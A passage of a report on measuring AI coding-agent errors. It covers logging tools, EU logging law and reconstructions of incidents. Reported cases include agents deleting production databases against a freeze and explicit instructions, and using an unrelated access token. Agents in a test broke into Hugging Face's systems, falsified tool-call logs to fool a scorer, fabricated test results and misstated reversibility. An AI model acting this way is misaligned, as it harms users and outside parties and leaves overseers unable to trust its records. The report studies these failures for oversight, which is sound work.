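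The independent studies are easier to check. Tang and colleagues have published their labels and the code behind their main results, so readers can dispute how individual episodes were labelled, but their miss rate for severe harm is just as uncertain.

### What each published figure measures

Two figures combine harm with a departure from the user's wishes, Anthropic's share of flagged sessions and Tang and colleagues' 11 severe episodes. Neither covers all the agents' work in its population. The rest measure something nearby:

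| Figure | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% irreversible (Anthropic) | Tool calls | Exposure to risk |
| 5% to 9% interrupted (Anthropic) | Turns | How users supervise the agent |
| 3% to 7% refused (Anthropic) | Permission prompts | Users' objections before an action |
| About 10% with a denial (Gusto, through Anthropic) | Sessions | Blocks, including false alarms |
| 6.3% and 2.4% (Anthropic) | Flagged sessions | Consequential errors, as a model graded them, in a selected group |
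| 11 in 20,574 (Tang and colleagues) | Episodes in published sessions | Hard-to-reverse errors that the developer complained about |
| 50.2% (Baumann and colleagues) | Prompts | Corrections, complaints and interruptions |
| 0.47 per 1,000 lines (Baumann and colleagues) | Added lines of code | Possible security weaknesses |
| 1.9% and 1.8% (Transluce) | Transcripts | Severe misconduct, whether or not it did harm |

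Anthropic is in the best position to turn one of these into a consequential-error rate. It would have to publish the share of sessions that its pipeline flags in each mode, then have people and a model grade a random sample of unflagged sessions from the same accounts. The sample would need to be large because harmful sessions are probably rare among unflagged ones. If reviewers found no harm in 3,000 unflagged sessions, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 1,000 harmful sessions per million.

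## Incidents reconstructed from agent records

Incident analysts start from a known harm and work back to the action that caused it. This makes incidents a good test of logs, because analysts can check whether each fact about the action was recorded in the agent's own trace or came from another source.

### Two deletions of production data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosted the app and its database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

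The second case is closer to the invented deletion. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine staging task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to Railway's servers. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

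In both cases, the conversation alone showed that the agent had violated its instructions. Lemkin's project was frozen, and PocketOS had told its agent not to run destructive commands unless asked to. A judge model could have counted both violations from the text if the operator had turned on content recording.

The target is harder to identify from a trace. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database (SFist, 2025), so an environment label on that agent's trace would probably have read "development". The database's address might not have helped either. One of Replit's fixes was to separate development and production databases, which suggests that the app had a single database for both. If so, the database counted as production only because it held real records, and the best clue in the trace was the freeze.

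A trace of the PocketOS incident with full content would have contained the call that deleted the volume, presumably with the volume's identifier. Everything else in the trace pointed to staging, so unless an earlier step had listed the volumes by name, an analyst would have needed Railway's records to learn that this one held production data.

Some of the information about permissions was also outside the trace. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token had been created to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. A trace can show which file a token came from, but the token's permissions are set at the provider, and PocketOS seems to have learned of them from the deletion. This account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, so it is one side's version.

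### Whether backups existed

Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that the deletion was final. The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverts database changes, and according to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes a press interview with Masad, instead credits the recovery to Replit. A judge model that read the conversation up to the agent's claim would have found only that false statement about reversibility.

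Much of the public evidence about this incident is the chat log that Lemkin posted. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement there that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. The database's own log could confirm the unauthorized commands. But the model gave panic as an explanation only after the event, because a user pressed it for one, so an analyst shouldn't record it as the cause. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent reportedly also fabricated test results and data.

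The assessment of whether PocketOS's data could be recovered changed within three days. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups disappeared with the database, and the company at first indicated that it couldn't recover either. On 27 April its chief executive told Crane that Railway had the data after all, and Tom's Hardware reports that the restoration was apparently complete. An analyst would have labelled the agent's action "irreversible" on 25 April and "reversible, after an outage" two days later, although the trace was identical on both days. Even if the harness had recorded reversibility at the time from the best information available, the entry would have been wrong, because Railway itself didn't yet know what it could restore.

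### Counting agents in the Hugging Face intrusion

The largest incident has much better records. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many of them began exchanging messages on an improvised board. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

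Three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the records. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face made its own reconstruction from the other side, and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its main figures. Each number rests on a different kind of record:

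| Figure | Record behind it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents on the board | Transcripts that matched a text search for the board's location | A few agents may be missing |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board | Agents also used other channels |
| About 700 agents in the attack | A model's classification of the transcripts | Some may have taken part only briefly |
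| About 17,600 actions in the attack | Logs that the agents left on a rented code sandbox | Covers only what Hugging Face could recover |

Even with a complete copy of the board, an analyst had to decide carefully what to count. The copy had about 1.2 million entries in the agents' message format, but most were fragments of roughly 6,000 files that the agents had split up to share. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

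The researchers also used the board to check how complete the transcripts were. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could find the author of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that this first set contained roughly 30% of agent activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with the simpler text search. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author.

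This check used a second source, as capture-recapture does, and it worked because the agents' board was a record that didn't depend on which transcripts OpenAI chose. Without the board, nobody could have told from the first 285 transcripts that most of the activity was missing. The second check still has a sampling error (93 in 100 has a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%), and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the activity. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' containers reset and wiped the recent part of a transcript.

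### What the transcripts left uncertain

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from points where an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that the researchers could test the method, which was accurate in most cases. An OpenTelemetry span has a start and an end time by default, so even a basic trace in that format would have included the missing times.

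A more serious problem is that some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agent had falsified a tool call, so the recorded command or its output differs from what happened. In one, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the logged result is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. They can't rule out subtler ones, and their classifier missed some examples that they found by other means.

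OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with the other finding if the graders and monitors read a different copy of the record, or if OpenAI's review missed these cases. Calculating an error rate by comparing intended and executed actions assumes that the log is accurate. That assumption failed here in about one transcript in 14, and the agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to fool the automated scorer they expected to read the log.

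The reasoning text, which Claude Code never exports, also led to a different conclusion about the agents' motives. Hugging Face, working from the agents' actions, inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. A model classified 100 agents that joined at the peak and labeled this as the primary motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts as the primary motive for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check those labels closely, and they note that the two motives often blur. The reasoning text was clearer about permission. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and the researchers found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

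Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the units of text a model reads), so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model use cost about $400,000, or some $300 per transcript. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent being studied, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The researchers say they aren't confident that they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

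### The lag between action and discovery

An error enters E only after somebody discovers it, and the incidents differ widely in how long that took.

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 18 July 2025, by the AI Incident Database's date | The same day, when Lemkin posted about it | Probably under a day |
| PocketOS | 24 April 2026 | By 25 April, when Crane published his account | A day at most |
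| Hugging Face, found by Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | By 13 July, when it cut off access | About two days |
| Hugging Face, found by OpenAI | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | Nine days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | At least 44 days |

The first lag is the least certain, since the incident database may have taken its date from Lemkin's post. The PocketOS date comes from Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, and some other accounts date the deletion itself to 25 April. Neither uncertainty matters much, because the owners were using both deleted databases and would soon have noticed the missing data.

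Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

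OpenAI connected its agents to the harm by matching identifiers across two companies' records. Replacing those identifiers with a single placeholder would have prevented the match, and replacing each one with a fixed code would have allowed it only if both companies had generated the codes in the same way.

OpenAI had earlier evidence. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI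 concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI also claims that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI reached that conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

The Medicare case has the longest lag between incident and discovery. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. A company that kept transcripts for 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, would have deleted the record at least two weeks before learning of the access. When an agent reaches a stranger's system, its owner sees no loss, such as missing orders, and so has no reason to search the records.

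Lags like these bias error rates computed too early. An analyst who calculated OpenAI's June error rate at the end of July would have counted the Medicare access in N as an ordinary successful call. If errors affecting third parties generally surface later than errors affecting the agent's own user, an early count will make agents look safer for outsiders than they are.

### Why cases don't add up to a rate

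These cases are good evidence about which fields matter. In the two deletions, the decisive facts were which database an identifier referred to and the state of that database's backups, and the provider held both. At OpenAI, the investigators needed exact times, a copy of the log that the agents couldn't alter and a full list of runs. METR has also set out what investigators should be able to establish after such an incident. According to The Decoder, this includes which safeguards were active.

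Like public incident lists, these cases can't show how often such incidents happen. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on X, and the press then reported them. Suppose two vendors' agents each delete ten production databases in a year (an invented figure). If one vendor's customers are founders who post about their work and the other's are banks, the first vendor might have five public incidents and the second none. A deletion that somebody quietly reverses in ten minutes is rarely reported.

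Like the collections of failed runs, case reports leave out the runs that went well. An agent that uses a token from an unrelated file looks alarming after the PocketOS incident, but no incident report shows how often agents do this without causing harm.

The Hugging Face reports come closest to giving a rate, because OpenAI launched the agents and should know how many there were. But Wijk and colleagues give the total only as "tens of thousands". The 700 attackers would be 7% of 10,000 agents but 0.8% of 90,000. The researchers also read only transcripts from agents that had found the board or shown signs of the intrusion, so the count may miss agents that misbehaved in other ways.

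Even with an exact total, the figure would not apply to other settings. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. A test with fewer broken tasks would very likely have produced fewer attackers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers get.

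In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents during its cyber tests, spread over 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The interval has to be based on runs rather than actions because an agent that oversteps once in a run is probably more likely to do so again. Calculating a rate per action would require the total number of actions in all 122 runs, including the 112 in which the institute found none that were unsanctioned.

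The institute's figure includes unsanctioned actions that did no material harm. It also comes from cyber tests, in which the agent's task is to break into systems, so it is weak evidence about an agent that edits spreadsheets. Still, another laboratory could run 122 similar tests and compare its result with 8.2%. It couldn't make such a comparison with the PocketOS incident.

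## Proposed additions to agent logs and legal logging duties

In both database deletions, the agent's trace did not contain the most important facts, so adding a field to it is only one possible remedy. Researchers have also proposed monitoring agents from outside, classifying their actions by how easy they are to undo, and collecting records from the services they use. European law will require logs from some AI systems, but it mostly lets the companies that keep the logs choose the fields.

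### Watching the agent from the operating system

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a monitor of the same name that runs beside the agent and needs no changes to its code. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight works in five steps:

1. A probe attaches to the encryption functions that the agent uses when it contacts the model. It copies each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption.
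2. Other probes report when a program starts, opens a file or makes a network connection.
3. A filter follows the agent's process and every process that it starts, and discards events from the rest of the machine.
4. A correlation engine links each model reply to the system events that followed from it.
5. A second language model reads the linked events and writes a security assessment with a confidence score.

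The correlation engine checks whether the agent's process started the program in question, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether text in the reply, such as a file name or command, reappears in the event.

This could have solved the main problem with the invented deletion. The kernel receives a command after the shell has filled in its variables, so when the database client starts, AgentSight should record the production address among its arguments, even though the model's reply contains `DATABASE_URL`. An analyst with a list of the company's production addresses could identify the target. AgentSight would also record the programs that a script such as `./reset_db.sh` starts. Because it runs separately, its record should survive if the developer kills the agent.

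The timing signal would fail, however, because the developer took 19 seconds to approve the command and the time window closes after half a second at most. The engine would have to rely on the process tree and the matching text. That may well be enough, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the engine links a reply to the right events.

They did measure the effect on speed, running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without:

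| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 128.0 seconds | 132.3 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.5 seconds | 23.6 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.4 seconds | 92.7 seconds | 0.4% |

The average increase is 2.9%. A model's response time varies between runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The figures exclude the price of the second model.

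The evidence on detection is three case studies. In one, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified an attack. In the other two, AgentSight found a research agent that kept repeating a failed search, and six coding agents that delayed one another by locking shared files. Zheng and colleagues report no test on ordinary runs, so the second model's false-alarm rate is unknown.

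AgentSight doesn't record who approved an action or what happens inside a remote service. When the Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's volume through Railway's servers, the operating system would have registered a connection to Railway, just as it would for a harmless request to list the volumes. The same problem arises when an agent deletes orders through a remote MCP server.

### Richer records from inside the agent

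AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, take the opposite approach and record more from within. AgentTrace is a Python package that wraps the agent's functions and writes three kinds of record:

- Operational records cover each function call, with its duration and summaries of its arguments and result.
- Cognitive records hold prompts, replies and any reasoning text that the model's provider makes available.
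- Contextual records cover calls to outside systems, such as the address of a web request or the number of rows that a database query affected.

The cognitive records would help the analyst judge intent, because they include the reasoning text that Claude Code leaves out of its exports. The contextual records could give the analyst an address or a row count without a judge model. But AgentTrace collects contextual records by modifying common Python libraries inside the agent's process. In the invented run, the shell started a separate database client, so there would be no contextual record of the deletion. The schema also has no field for a permission decision or reversibility.

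AlSayyad and colleagues claim that AgentTrace adds minimal overhead, but they report no timings and don't test whether the extra records help anyone diagnose a failure. AgentTrace should still reduce missing data because it falls back to a local file if it can't reach the tracing server and checks each record against the schema when writing it.

In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial platform built on OpenTelemetry that does more about permission. Most of them work at Algen.AI, the company behind it. Traccia looks for guardrail checks and ranks the evidence for them by reliability. The best evidence is a span that a developer has marked as a guardrail, followed by a signal from the model's provider, such as a reply that a content filter cut short. The weakest is a keyword in a tool's error message. The outcome of each finding can be a log entry, a warning or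 a block. When a run ends, Traccia also lists the guardrails that appear to be missing.

For the invented deletion, that list might have included an entry for a missing check on the shell tool. The same entry would appear on every harmless run by that agent, so it describes the agent's set-up, not the action. Traccia also has a queue in which compliance staff approve or reject flagged traces. It stores their decisions separately from the raw traces, which keeps the decisions available after the traces expire. But a reviewer can reject the trace of a deletion only after the rows are gone, so an analyst would have to separate such reviews from approvals given before an action.

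Naik and colleagues demonstrate the platform on one example, an assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan. It screens the request for manipulation and personal data, calls a model, and passes the recommendation to a person. None of the phases they describe includes a tool call that changes another system, and they report no measurements of accuracy or cost.

### Sorting calls by whether someone can undo them

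Reversibility was the fact that neither the OpenTelemetry conventions nor the harness logs had a field for. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a position paper from IBM, argue that the platform running an agent should sort every tool call into one of three classes:

- Reversible: someone can undo the call.
- Compensable: another action can make up for it, as a refund makes up for a payment.
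- Irreversible: neither is possible.

The platform would refuse irreversible calls that lacked a higher level of authorisation. If the harness logged each call's reversibility class, an analyst could use it to choose which calls to count in N and which ones a judge model should read.

The extra authorisation might have stopped the Cursor agent, which had no instruction to delete anything. It would probably not have saved the invented orders, because the developer, who believed the command would clear staging, would have approved it again unless the prompt named the database.

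Steinder and Franke acknowledge that tools rarely declare their side effects, so they want the platform to do the sorting. The platform could use MCP's optional hints about destructive tools, but these describe a tool rather than a particular call. Steinder and Franke rate this part of their proposal as partly built, with prototypes but no complete specification. They also note that nobody has settled the unit of observation for agents. This is the same difficulty as choosing N. A single model call is too small to judge, and a whole run takes a lot of resources to record.

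### What incident investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the investigator's needs and work back to what companies should keep. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace an accident through a chain of causes. For an agent, the chain includes how its developer built it, the circumstances in which it ran, and its errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To test which causes apply, investigators need three kinds of information:

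- Activity logs: prompts, outside information, reasoning, actions, and the inputs and outputs of each component around the model.
- System documentation: the exact version of the model and the system, with a log of changes.
- Tool information: what each tool can do, what the agent did with it, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after.

Recording the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart in Ezell and colleagues' example, could fill the largest gap. A record of the cart before and after each step would have revealed the wrong item in Operator's food order. In the invented deletion, the log would show 48,210 rows before the command and none after it. A harness with staging's normal row count, about 500, could have detected the mismatch before running the delete.

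Knowing how the agent got access would have mattered at PocketOS, where it reportedly used a token from an unrelated file. Ezell and colleagues' table of information needs has no separate entry for human approval of an action, although the logs of the components around the model could record it.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Using public information, they could name likely causes but could not determine why the agent had obeyed the instructions. The case illustrates the need for better records, but they did not test whether their list would have been enough.

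Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* to produce a similar list for security incidents. They separate the autonomy a system's design allows from the autonomy the agent had during the incident, which is roughly the difference between a permission mode and the approvals a person gave. They also want the identity behind each tool call, so an analyst can tell whether the agent acted with a user's own access rights. For agents that use a screen, they suggest translating click positions into the names of the buttons clicked.

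The table compares what each proposal would add to a log.

| Proposal | Intended and executed action | Permission state | Target environment | Reversibility | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model's request and its local effects | None | Address, when the agent connects directly | None | Speed on three tasks; three case studies |
| AgentTrace | Function calls, reasoning, some outside calls | None | Web addresses, for supported libraries | None | Working package; no published measurements |
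| Traccia | Model calls and other spans | Guardrail outcomes; later reviews | No dedicated field described | No dedicated field described | One worked example |
| Steinder and Franke | A link from each output back to its causes | Authorisation for irreversible calls | Not specified | Three classes | Prototypes of parts |
| Ezell and colleagues | Full activity logs | How the agent got access | Tool and service | Tool's state before and after | Recommendations |

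### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires logs only from systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

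- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release;
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation.

Article 12 requires specific log fields for only one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item is close to an approval field, so lawmakers asked for one where they thought it important. The appliedAI Institute notes in its guidance on record-keeping that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record.

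Two further articles require logs to be kept for at least six months. Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that put a system on the market, and Article 26(6) applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Six months is long enough to cover the 44 days or more that passed before OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Medicare portal, and six times as long as Claude Code keeps local transcripts by default. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that it may still be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. They also note that these articles don't specify fields for tool calls or for tasks that one agent passes to another.

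The logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, that law took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

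Pustozerova and colleagues say that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems kept its original date of 2 August 2026. If they are right, providers may have to report incidents for 16 months while Article 12 does not yet require them to log those incidents.

The Act's logging rules probably don't cover ordinary coding agents. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. Writing software and managing a car rental company's database aren't among them, so the rules would probably not have applied to the agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS. A company that set up the same kind of agent to rank job applicants could well be covered, because a system's intended purpose determines its class. The case of a coding agent that only edits a bank's credit-scoring program is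 less clear, though the agent doesn't assess anyone itself.

### The international logging standard

Technical standards may supply some of the detail that the Act omits. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems. Voting on the draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025) ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that the text had reached the final-draft stage. ISO's page for the standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, has listed it as "under publication".

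A related European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. It reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft, on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave companies about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. The European version matters legally because, as Smith explains, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act.

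ISO describes its standard as a set of common capabilities, requirements and an information model for use with a risk management system. Its summary doesn't mention agents, tool calls or permissions. If each company's risk assessment determines which events it logs, two companies could follow the standard and still produce logs that an analyst can't combine.

### Cost and privacy

Added running time looks like the smallest burden. Storage and extra queries could matter more, but a company needn't collect everything about every call. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes a million calls, of which 50,000 are deletions, payments or outgoing messages, and that checking a target's state takes 0.2 seconds. Checking before and after every call would take about 111 hours, while checking only the 50,000 would take under six. Ezell and colleagues propose a similarly selective approach to retention,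 with logs stored longer when an agent has access to things like a user's shopping accounts. Selective checking depends on the harness recognising risky calls in advance, and it would miss a delete inside a harmless-looking script.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because the most informative records are also the most sensitive. AgentSight reads every prompt in plain text. The full database address, which makes the tool so useful in the invented case, would often contain the login name and password, so AgentSight could copy a production password into a log that many more people can read. A company would need to remove the password and keep the address, which is harder than blanking out the whole argument.

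Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs but put redacted versions in incident reports, and hand over more if investigators ask. Some customers have agreements under which the model's provider stores nothing, so this option isn't available to them. Pustozerova and colleagues also want to separate what a company records from what it discloses. They suggest reports that use broad categories and no free text, since a category such as "production" reveals little about anyone.

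Reporting errors in broad categories can hide rare ones. Privacy rules often suppress categories with very few entries because readers might work out whom they describe. If a regulator published only categories with at least ten reports, splitting Tang and colleagues' 11 hard-to-reverse episodes between two vendors would put at least one vendor below the threshold, and its most serious errors would disappear from the published figures. An auditor with confidential access to the counts could still see these errors, but the public could not.

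### When the measured party fills in the fields

A company that reports its own agent's error rate has a reason to record doubtful actions favourably. Steinder and Franke's scheme would also give tool authors a reason to label their tools "reversible", because tools with that label would trigger fewer requests for authorisation. Agents can also tamper with records, as OpenAI's agents did in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read.

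Traccia uses a hash, a short code computed from a record, to reveal later edits to that record. But if an agent falsifies a command's output before Traccia computes the hash, the false record will pass every check. AgentSight's records are harder to falsify because it observes the machine instead of relying on the agent's account of events, but an agent that gained administrator rights could probably switch AgentSight off.

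*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that tool providers, as well as the companies that deploy agents, keep logs. This is the most useful reply to the objection because the provider often has facts that the agent's trace lacks. Railway's records would show which volume an agent deleted and with which token, regardless of what the agent or its operator recorded. The provider's log could also serve as the second list needed for a capture-recapture estimate. However, providers have their own interests, and one in Railway's position might prefer to blame the agent rather than its own access tokens.

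Using the two logs together also requires matching their entries, which is hard when the developer and the agent share a login. An agent identifier in each request would solve this, and the same 2024 paper discusses such identifiers as a way for providers to decide which agents to serve. Neither AgentTrace nor Traccia has published a test that checks the agent's log against an outside provider's.

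### Reversibility depends on the target

Steinder and Franke's classes separate a deletion from a read but don't show whether anyone could recover the data. A deletion ten minutes after a backup would get the same class as one from a database with no backups, unless the platform queries the database.

Querying the target system is better where possible. The target could return the time of its last backup, where the backup is stored, and how long it keeps deleted data. At PocketOS, the backup location would have been the warning sign, because the backups were in the volume that the agent was about to delete. These facts are more useful than the label "reversible" because an analyst can reassess them later. The facts can still be incomplete, as Railway's first assessment was, so the log should allow dated corrections.

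Steinder and Franke also suggest making more actions reversible, through dry runs and through sandboxes that hold changes in a separate copy until someone accepts them. In the invented example, a dry run of the delete would have reported 48,210 rows, and the developer would probably have stopped. These methods don't work for emails or for outside services that offer no preview.

An answer that is correct at the time of the call can become outdated, as Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with later edits showed. A reversibility field can therefore help an analyst decide which calls belong in N. To decide whether a deletion belongs in E, the analyst needs a later record of what the company recovered, how long that took and what it lost.
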